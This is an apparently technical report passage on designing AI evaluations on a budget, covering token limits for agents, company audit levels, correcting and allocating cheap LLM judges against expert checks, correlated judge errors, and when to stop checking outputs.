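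On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. So an evaluator may need repeated runs to tell whether a new version is better than the old one, even if a single run per task is the best way to estimate either version's failure rate.

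Repetition also shows whether a system gets a task right every time, as with the customer-service conversations in τ-bench.

### Giving each attempt more computing power

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. A limit that is too low causes bias, which the variance formula doesn't include and a larger sample doesn't reduce. An agent that needs 30 million tokens will fail at a limit of 2 million no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the task.

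AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Testing it with 500 independent runs at the lower limit would give a standard error of about one percentage point, but the result would understate what the model can do by 25 points.

The post reports tests by AISI and Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The longer runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the evaluator with 500 expert checks per version spends another $10 on each run, the sample falls to 416 outputs. This raises the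 standard error by about a tenth, which is worth accepting to avoid a large bias.

The main study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with unusually high limits. The table shows the average gains across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain |
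|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Tokens may still matter on the two software benchmarks despite the small gains there, because the highest limits in common use are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, extra tokens seem to achieve very little. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

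Low limits are especially misleading for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations on these benchmarks and a set of hacking tasks. Later models could solve more tasks on all six, and solved them more reliably on five. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones generally kept improving. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low to show much of what this year's model can do.

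A low token limit can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. Models completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

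These results describe what a model can achieve, which may be better than what a user gets. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave it credit if any of them was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Giving credit for any correct answer is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked. It is less reasonable for medical diagnosis, because a patient who receives ten different diagnoses is not much better off.

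They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Splitting the tokens helps only if each attempt still has enough to make progress on the problem.

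A common way to choose the limit is to raise it until the score levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this gives no definite answer if the score never does. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at low limits because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then eventually climbs again because hopeless runs continue for longer. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a business buying an agent, but it's probably too low for an evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker, who may be willing to pay more per success.

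### Auditing a company in more depth

Depth means something different in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which examine a whole company as well as its models. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much access the auditors have, how much work they do and how confident they can be in the result.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss |
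|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, from the outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more detail, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
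| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. An evaluator with $100,000 can't afford any of these. A funder with $1.2 million could pay for two to four level 1 audits, or perhaps one level 2 audit, so the choice between depth and breadth applies to companies as well as outputs.

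The argument for depth is again mainly about bias. A company may have a riskier model in internal use, with wider permissions than its public product, and thousands of extra checks on the public product would never reveal it. At level 2, auditors also confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, and rerun some of the company's own evaluations to see whether it picked the flattering ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for companies building the most capable systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. These levels are a proposal, without a measured trade-off between depth and breadth like the one for 4 versus 16 edits.

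## Dividing the work between cheap judges and experts

An evaluator who can afford 500 expert checks on a version can usually afford many more checks by a language model, which may judge a short reply for about five cents, compared with $50 for an expert. Collecting 100,000 of these verdicts gives a more precise estimate of how the model would rate the system, but it doesn't correct the model's errors. Experts are still necessary, but they can spend some of their time measuring how far off the model's verdicts are.

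### Correcting the judge

*Prediction-powered inference* describes a way to divide the work between a cheap judge and experts. The judge scores all the outputs, and the experts check a random subset. The evaluator compares their verdicts on that subset to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts this error from the judge's average score across all the outputs.

Suppose the judge flags 4,000 of 100,000 outputs, or 4%. Experts check a random 500 of all the outputs and find 30 failures (6%), but the judge flagged only 24 of those 500 (4.8%). The judge's figure for the subset was 1.2 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 4% + 1.2 points, or 5.2%. This is lower than the 6% from the experts' sample alone because the judge flagged a larger share of the subset than of all outputs, which suggests that the subset was a little worse than average.

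The general formula is

estimate = (judge's average over N outputs) + (average of expert verdict − judge's verdict over n outputs)

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the subset is random and the experts are right. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the method to survey statisticians of the 1970s, who called it the difference estimator.

A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

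variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts)/N + (variance of the judge's errors)/n

If the errors vary more than the experts' verdicts do, the evaluator would be better off ignoring the judge. A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight, which is close to zero for a useless judge. With the best weight,

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where σ² is the variance of the experts' verdicts and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs. When N is much larger than n, the judge's own sampling error is negligible, and n expert checks are worth n/(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.77, 500 expert checks give the precision of about 1,230. With a correlation of 0.3, they give the precision of only about 550.

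Getting the full benefit requires the judge to score a large sample. If the better judge scored only 2,000 outputs, the 500 expert checks would be equivalent to about 950. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with a squared correlation of 0.70 and 2,000 judged outputs, where 65 human reviews are equivalent to 200.

### How good the judge has to be

Developers rarely report a judge's correlation with experts, but Chen and colleagues show how to calculate it from more familiar figures. If p is the failure rate, d is the judge's detection power, a is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, and q is the share of all outputs it flags, then

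ρ = (d − a) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

The table applies this to three judges when 5% of outputs fail.

| Detection power | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Verdicts that are wrong | Correlation | Rounded value of 500 expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1% | 2.2% | 0.77 | 1,200 |
| 76% | 10% | 10.7% | 0.42 | 600 |
| 50% | 8% | 10.1% | 0.30 | 550 |

False alarms are the main problem, because there are 19 good outputs for every failure. Accuracy is also a poor way to choose a judge. A program that never flagged anything would be wrong only 5% of the time, less often than two of the judges in the table, but it would catch no failures.

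Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found real examples of this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, giving 56 judge-system pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate. The researchers calculated that using Sonnet as the judge would require four times as many human labels as using no judge. Only 6 of the 56 pairs reduced the number of human labels needed, and none did on MMMU-Pro, an exam that includes images.

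These results understate how many labels a judge can save, because they depend on an older correction. That correction infers the share of right answers from the judge's acceptance rate, using separate estimates of how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. When the experts check a random sample, algebra shows that this method saves labels only if ρ² is above 0.5. PPI++ saves some labels with any judge that correlates with the experts, provided the sample is large enough to set the weight well. The savings are still small when the judge is poor. The published figures imply that Sonnet would save at most 20% of the labels on GPT-5.5, even with PPI++.

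*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests a sensible rule of thumb, based on simulations: look for a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with the human labels (a correlation of about 0.63). When the squared correlation was below 0.2, adding the judge helped less than collecting 25% more human labels would have.

### Which outputs the experts should check

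The experts don't have to check a purely random sample. An evaluator can divide the outputs into groups, sample at random within each one, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs. *Proportional sampling* gives each group checks in proportion to its size. *Neyman allocation* also takes account of how much the verdicts vary within the group:

checks in a group ∝ (group's share of outputs) × √[f(1 − f)]

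where f is the failure rate within the group. A group in which nearly everything passes needs fewer checks for its size than one in which half the outputs fail.

The outputs can be grouped by whether the judge flags or passes them. The best judge in the table above flags 4.75% of outputs, and 80% of those are real failures. About 1.3% of the outputs it passes are also failures. Assuming the judge has scored enough outputs that the size of each group is known, an evaluator with 500 expert checks could divide them between the two groups in several ways.

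| How to divide 500 expert checks | Flagged | Passed | Standard error | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the judge | 24 | 476 | 0.97 points | 25 |
| Proportional | 24 | 476 | 0.62 points | 25 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 0.68 points | 203 |
| Neyman | 76 | 424 | 0.56 points | 66 |
| Flagged outputs only | 500 | 0 | No estimate | 400 |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate and also finds more than twice as many failures as proportional sampling. An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures to repair would find even more by checking the flagged outputs, though the judge has already flagged those failures.

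Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. Choi and colleagues suggest running a pilot of ten checks in each group and using the results to allocate the rest. Ten passes would give a group an estimated variance of zero, so they add half a pass and half a failure to each group's count before calculating its variance.

One test compared ways of allocating labels among GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number, 2.46 with proportional sampling, and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman allocation, which uses the true variances. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, by the standard formula. Equal allocation did badly because most of the answers fell into one or two groups, which got too few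 labels. Proportional sampling seems the better default, since it came within 0.05 points of the ideal and needs no pilot.

### How much to spend on each

The cheap judge uses part of the budget too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to split the money. Their simpler policy has the judge score every sampled output and sends a fixed share of them, chosen at random, to the expert. The best share is

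√[(judge's cost / expert's cost) × E/(V − E)]

where E is the judge's mean squared error (for pass-or-fail verdicts, the share that are wrong) and V is the variance of the expert's verdicts.

For the judge that is wrong on 2.2% of outputs, at five cents a verdict, the formula sends about 2.9% of outputs to an expert. A budget of $25,000 then covers about 16,800 outputs, of which experts check 483. The result is as precise as 1,030 expert checks would be, when the same money would have bought 500. For either of the judges that are wrong on more than 10% of outputs, E is larger than V and the policy is to send everything to the expert. (PPI++ could still get a little out of those judges by giving their verdicts a small weight.)

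The *active* policy sends an output to the expert more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it. The probability of sending it is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, capped at 100%. If the judge is wrong on 1% of simple requests and 16% of complicated ones, a complicated request should be four times as likely to go to the expert. As in importance sampling, reweighting the results keeps the estimate unbiased.

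Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the policy on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the replies of two models. They estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 to within about 5 percentage points, using roughly 40% of the budget needed for the expensive rater alone. That rater was a language model, taking the majority of ten verdicts, so the result doesn't show that a business could cut its human reviewers by 60%. The researchers had also set the policy using comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they had to learn it from 200 initial checks.

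On a dataset where people had judged whether answers were correct and supported by a source, the active policy was only slightly better than the fixed share because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor. A policy given perfect information about the judge's errors would often have done much better.

The same principle applies to repeated verdicts from the judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* collects more verdicts on the outputs whose scores vary most, which works better than spreading the queries evenly. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, extends the problem to judges that differ in price and reliability.

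### Whether a system's confidence shows where to look

All this targeting depends on some sign of where the failures are. The cheapest sign is the system's own confidence, but it's often much too high. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points.

Inflated confidence is harmless if the failures still get lower confidence scores than the good outputs. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If it is below 0.5, an evaluator who checks the least confident outputs first will tend to find fewer failures than one who picks at random.

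On MMLU-Pro, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by its confidence reduced the error from about 2.8 points to 2.46, as much as about a quarter more labels would have.

Other models' confidence is almost the same whether they are right or wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models that review recommendations and accept or reject them. Qwen3-next-80b's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so no sensible threshold could separate the two. Gemma-3-27b's confidence was much more informative, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances. An evaluator should therefore check how a particular model's confidence differs between right and wrong decisions before relying on it.

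Another model can supply the confidence score instead. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a second model calculates how probable it finds each step an agent takes. When the budget allowed one check per run, checking the least probable step led to the repair of a planted error 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for checking a random step. These are large gains, but planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's natural mistakes. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the scores shown to the agent had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

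### Several judges with the same weaknesses

Some evaluators try to make up for a weak judge by asking several and taking the majority verdict. If five judges are each wrong 35% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 24% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, and the judging costs five times as much.

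Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, simulated the cases in between. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on good outputs and on bad ones. With independent errors, five verdicts improved it by 11 points over one. The gain shrank as they made the errors more alike, and disappeared when the errors were identical. With real judges, five verdicts reached 80% when the errors had little in common and 72% when they shared a cause. (The real-judge figures need some caution, because the paper's measures of dependence are hard to reconcile. Judges from different model families shared the fewest errors but also had the strongest measured association.)

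The earlier formula for effective sample size also works for judges if the evaluator treats the panel as one group and uses the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent.

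Adding more judges barely helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Their average correlation was 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent judges, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.8. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models judging how sentences relate to one another were worth about two.

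Changing which judges are on the panel is more useful. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels still became slightly more accurate, because the strong models had been duplicating one another's judgments.

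Choosing models from different developers makes their mistakes less alike, to some extent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it didn't reduce the blind spot, where both models accept a false claim and reject the true one.

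Judges from different companies don't always have less correlated errors than judges from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two judges with the most similar errors were the larger Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies. The larger Qwen model's errors were less similar to those of a smaller Qwen model.

Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took a specialised decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of several datasets and had three language models judge the same cases. On one dataset, 33 of the language models' 36 verdicts repeated the decision model's mistake, compared with about 18 expected by chance. On another, 35 of 36 did, compared with an expected 15. Because agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, an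 evaluator should measure how often their errors overlap on expert-checked outputs before paying for a panel.

### Choosing between systems with few checks

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which of several systems is best. Experts comparing two of them can skip requests on which both give the same answer, because those requests can't affect the choice between the two. If the two systems give different answers on 10% of requests, a random sample of 500 contains only about 50 useful cases.

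In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) turn this into an exact stopping rule for comparing several procedures for answering a fixed batch of questions. For each procedure other than the current leader, the evaluator adds its lead over the leader on the questions already checked to the most it could gain on the rest. Checking can stop when no other procedure could finish ahead of the leader by more than a tolerance set in advance.

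For example, suppose one reviewer answers four questions A, B, A, D and another answers A, C, B, D. They differ only on the second and third questions. If an expert finds that the answer to the second is B, the first reviewer leads by one and the other can at most tie, so the expert can choose the first reviewer without checking any more answers. If the answer were D, both reviewers would be wrong on that question, and the expert would have to check the third as well.

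When Bui and Mai applied the rule to MMLU questions, picking the most informative check each time took an average of 222.7 checks, compared with 239.2 for the best fixed order. On a set of numerical reports, the averages were 157.3 and 159.2. Picking each check this way is therefore a small improvement over a fixed order, and most of the benefit probably comes from knowing when to stop.

What the experts check matters more. Two models in the study each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When they reviewed a third model's draft answers, GPT-5.4-mini finished with 813 right and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 762. Haiku corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones. Choosing a reviewer by the accuracy of the reviewed answers instead of by solo scores raised accuracy on new MMLU questions by 2.94 points, but made no difference on the numerical reports.

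Checking only the cases where two procedures disagree can show which is better, but not how good it is. In a study of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures disagreed on five, and checking those five showed that the procedures were tied. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare. Two chatbots will rarely write the same reply, so someone would first have to decide which differences matter.

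### When the judge misses what the system misses

A judge may miss the same failures that the system tends to produce, particularly if both are versions of the same model. Suppose that 5% of outputs fail. Ordinary failures make up 4% of all outputs, and the judge catches 95% of them. The other failures, 1% of all outputs, come from a misinterpretation that the judge also makes, and it catches none of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of good outputs.

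This is the best judge from the earlier table, with an overall detection power of 76%. It flags 4.75% of outputs, which is very close to the true failure rate, but only because false alarms offset most of the missed failures in the count. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would think the judge was excellent.

The expert sample still corrects the estimated failure rate. It may also reveal the blind spot, but only if experts check some outputs that the judge passed, not just those it flagged. Under Neyman allocation, experts check 424 of the passed outputs and should find four or five of the shared failures.

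A second judge with the same blind spot helps very little here. If two judges each missed 24% of failures independently, about 6% would get past both. In this example 20% get past both, because the judges share a blind spot and only their other misses are independent. The second judge also adds false alarms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an analysis showing that a second check can be harmful. If it misses the same failures as the first and rejects some good outputs, failures make up a larger share of the outputs that pass.

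A stronger judge may help when there is one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise answers with and without feedback from a user, then tested whether judges could recognise the version that used the feedback in cases where it should have won. On revisions by the small model Qwen3-8B, the model itself was right 67.6% of the time, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.8% of the time. On revisions by a large model, Gemini and the model itself did about equally badly, at 54.6% and 54.4%. Evaluators of the most advanced systems will often have no clearly stronger model to turn to.

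Rare shared failures are the most dangerous, because the correction can make the evaluator overconfident. Suppose the judge passes all 100,000 outputs and the experts find nothing wrong in a random 500. Because the judge and the experts agree on all 500, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero. But the experts' sample is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, and the judge's 100,000 verdicts don't lower that limit unless the evaluator has separate evidence that the judge would have caught the failures. More agreement between models can't provide that evidence, for the same reason that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without any correct answers.

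Catching failures that the judges share requires a check that fails for different reasons, such as a program that recalculates a figure from the original data, or complaints from users. Experts should also keep checking a random sample of outputs that every judge has passed, though this works only for fairly common problems. In the example, where the blind spot affects 1 output in 100, 424 such checks have about a 99% chance of finding at least one shared failure. If it affected 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 36%, slightly lower than the 39% from 500 random checks with no judge.

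## When another check is not worth its cost

Experts who check outputs that every judge has passed will mostly find nothing wrong, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop. There are three good reasons to stop, and they can lead to very different numbers of checks.

An evaluator may have any of three reasons to stop checking. First, the estimate may already be precise enough. Measuring a failure rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 checks. Second, the evidence may already settle the question. An evaluator who only has to show that the failure rate is below 1% can stop after 299 checks with no failures, by the formula for clean results. Third, the next check may cost more than it will save on average. That could happen after 5,000 checks or before the first one, depending on what is at stake.

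Targets for precision or proof are easier to work with, because the evaluator doesn't have to guess how much damage a failure would do. But the evaluator still needs a reason to choose a margin of 2 points instead of 4, and often the only reason is convention.

### The value of one more check

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new version has a particular defect. If it does, the defect appears in 1% of outputs, and releasing the version would lose $200,000. A check costs $50 and always detects the defect when it appears. Seeing the defect once lets the developer repair it before release at negligible cost.

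With no checks, the expected loss is 10% of $200,000, or $20,000. If the evaluator commits to n checks in advance, a defect gets past all of them with probability 0.99^n, so the total expected cost is

50n + 20,000 × 0.99^n

The first check saves $200 on average, and each later one saves 1% less than the one before. The 138th saves $50.47 and the 139th saves $49.97, so the best fixed plan is 138 checks, which lowers the total expected cost from $20,000 to about $11,900.

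An evaluator who looks at each result as it arrives can do slightly better. After n clean checks, the probability that the version has the defect is

0.1 × 0.99^n / (0.1 × 0.99^n + 0.9)

The next check is worth this probability × 1% × $200,000, which is more than $50 as long as the probability is above 2.5%. After 138 clean checks the probability is still 2.7%, so the evaluator continues, and stops after 146 clean checks. The stopping point is later than in the fixed plan because an evaluator who updates pays for the last checks only if no earlier check has found the defect, while one following the fixed plan pays for them regardless. The total expected cost falls by about another $330, to about $11,570.

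| Loss if the defect gets out | Best fixed plan | Clean checks before stopping | Chance the defect is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 69 | 75 | 5% |
| $200,000 | 138 | 146 | 2.5% |
| $1 million | 299 | 309 | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 528 | 538 | 0.05% |

The number of checks grows much more slowly than the loss. A loss of $10 million justifies only about seven times as many checks as a loss of $100,000. In every row, the evaluator stops when the remaining expected loss is about $5,000, which is the cost of a check divided by the share of outputs that show the defect. The version may still have the defect at that point, since a version with the defect would pass 146 checks 23% of the time.

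The stopping point also depends heavily on the 10% starting figure, which is harder to defend than the cost of a check. The evaluator would stop after 72 clean checks with a starting figure of 5%, and after 227 with 20%.

Rarer defects can justify fewer checks. If the defect showed in only 1 output in 1,000, the first check would save $20 on average and cost $50, so the evaluator shouldn't buy any, even though a release with the defect would still lose $200,000. An error-free judge that cost five cents per check would be worth using about 6,000 times.

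### When no result would change the decision

The $200,000 in these calculations is the amount that finding the defect would save. If a repair cost $150,000, finding the defect would save only $50,000, and the first check would just break even. If a repair meant a delay costing $250,000, the developer would do better to release the version anyway, and a check would be worth nothing. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, a 2026 paper on choosing tests before a repair, gives the general rule that a test has no value for a decision if the same option is best whatever the test shows.

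A quick way to rule out a plan is to compare its cost with the value of a perfect answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) calls that value the expected value of perfect information, and says that stopping is rational once even perfect information would not justify the expense. In the original example it is $20,000, the price of 400 checks, so no plan that is certain to use more than 400 checks can be worthwhile.

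More accurate information can also cost more than it saves. In a heart disease example from *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), adding scans and invasive tests to an exercise test made predictions more accurate, but lowered the loss from wrong decisions only from 0.424 to 0.416. The extra tests cost 0.04 on the same scale, five times what they saved. Those costs were illustrative, but an evaluator can easily make the same mistake by paying for accuracy that won't change what anyone does.

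*HB-PVI* (2026) examines a policy for deciding whether to pay for labelled examples from each new user of software that recognises people's activities. Under the main cost assumptions, one more label was worth exactly zero in all 470 decisions, so the policy bought none and kept the general model for all 47 people.

That calculation covered only the next label, which can be misleading. Suppose the developer in the defect example will delay a release only after seeing two failures. The first check alone can't change the decision, so a one-step calculation puts its value at zero and the evaluator never starts. But if the defect exists, 200 checks have a 60% chance of finding it at least twice. Those checks would save about $11,900 on average and cost $10,000. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* acknowledges this weakness in its own rule. An evaluator who gets a value of zero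 should repeat the calculation for a whole batch.

### Stopping when faults become hard to find

Evaluators often keep looking for faults after they find the first. When each fault found is worth v and each check costs c, another check is worthwhile if its chance of finding a fault is above c/v. A law firm that pays £5 to screen a document and saves £200 for each relevant one it finds should stop when fewer than 1 in 40 of the remaining documents are likely to be relevant.

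*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to image classifiers. A person labels images one at a time, starting with those the classifier is least sure about, and each label shows whether the classifier was wrong. In the paper's main example, a label costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, so the break-even rate is 5%. Nobody can observe the current chance of finding a fault, so AdaStop estimates it from the last 20 labels.

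The table gives the results for 10,000 images, of which the classifier got 1,196 wrong.

| When to stop | Images labelled | Faults found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStop | 23.5% | 79.0% | $16,552 |
| After 50 labels in a row with no fault | 32.9% | 90.1% | $18,272 |
| After 100 labels in a row with no fault | 56.1% | 98.8% | $18,015 |
| Never (label everything) | 100% | 100% | $13,920 |

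AdaStop did better than labelling everything, but worse than stopping after 50 clean labels. The published figures suggest it stopped much too early. Between its stopping point and that of the 50-label rule, about 14% of labels revealed a fault, nearly three times the break-even rate.

The trouble is that AdaStop averages over only the last 20 labels, so the fault rate falls below 5% only when none of them finds a fault. That happens fairly often by luck. When 10% of labels are still finding faults, a given run of 20 will find none 12% of the time. This also explains why AdaStop stopped at the same label for every threshold from 1% to 5%, which Shen and colleagues attribute to sharp drops in the fault rate. Averaging over the last 100 labels instead raised the share of faults found to 90%.

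The problem is even clearer when the images are in random order. The chance of finding a fault then stays at about 12%, so every label is worth its cost, but AdaStop stopped after about 1% of the images, having found about 1% of the faults. The c/v rule is sound, but it needs a better estimate of the current fault rate than 20 labels can give.

When the most uncertain images came first, AdaStop found 65% to 84% of the faults using roughly 9% to 30% of the labels, across three sets of images and four kinds of neural network. Shen and colleagues haven't tried it on language models, where the assumption that every fault is worth the same would also be hard to accept because many failures would be repeats.

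Software testers have dealt with that problem in *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed a solution from ecology. An ecologist who has trapped insects in a forest can estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a species not yet caught, and a tester can estimate the chance that the next check will reveal a new kind of fault. The usual estimate is the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once, divided by the number of checks.

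Suppose 500 checks turn up 25 failures of nine kinds, and four of those kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next check finds a new kind is about 4/500, or 0.8%. If finding a new kind of failure is worth $10,000 to the developer, the next check is worth about $80, and the evaluator should continue if a check costs less than that. If only two kinds had appeared once, the next check would be worth about $40, and the evaluator should stop if a check costs more than that.

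Böhme tested such estimates on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate. They could prevent much waste, because Google's fuzzing service was giving each project about the same amount of time, even though some stopped producing anything new within hours and others were still making progress after days. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) leaves the question of when it is safe to stop, and at what remaining risk, largely to future research.

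### Whether the faults or the method have run out

A falling rate of discovery may only mean that this way of searching has stopped working. This is a serious objection to all these rules, and Böhme partly accepts it, since the estimates cover only the fuzzer's search space. Shen and colleagues also warn that their assumption may fail when faults cluster in unexpected places. In the main example, AdaStop missed 251 faults, all on images about which the classifier was relatively confident.

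Suppose the 146 clean checks in the defect example all covered English requests. The evaluator also thinks there is a 5% chance of a separate defect that appears in 2% of Spanish replies and would cost another $200,000. The English checks provide no evidence about this defect, so the first Spanish check is worth $200, while the next English check is worth slightly less than $50.

If a method finds few new faults, that is a reason to stop using it, but an evaluator should usually try another before stopping altogether, such as testing in a different language, using hostile prompts or checking a plain random sample. If the new method quickly finds faults, then faults remained that the old one was no longer finding. It becomes more plausible that few faults remain when several quite different methods all find very little.

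### Stopping at a chosen precision

Optstop, the tool that AISI released in August 2026, mainly stops testing when its estimate of the success rate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool tracks a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies the same approach to repeated runs of one task and to a whole group of tasks. For noisy results, a fallback rule stops the run when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

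Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a single success at a dangerous task may be exactly what the evaluator needs to know about. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials without this safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. (The simulation used the safeguard for any rate below 10%, so the default setting may give less protection.)

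Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with ten runs of each of 200 tasks. All the trials ran while optstop worked in the background, so Pilditch could compare the score at the stopping point with the final score. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and by 2.2 at most.

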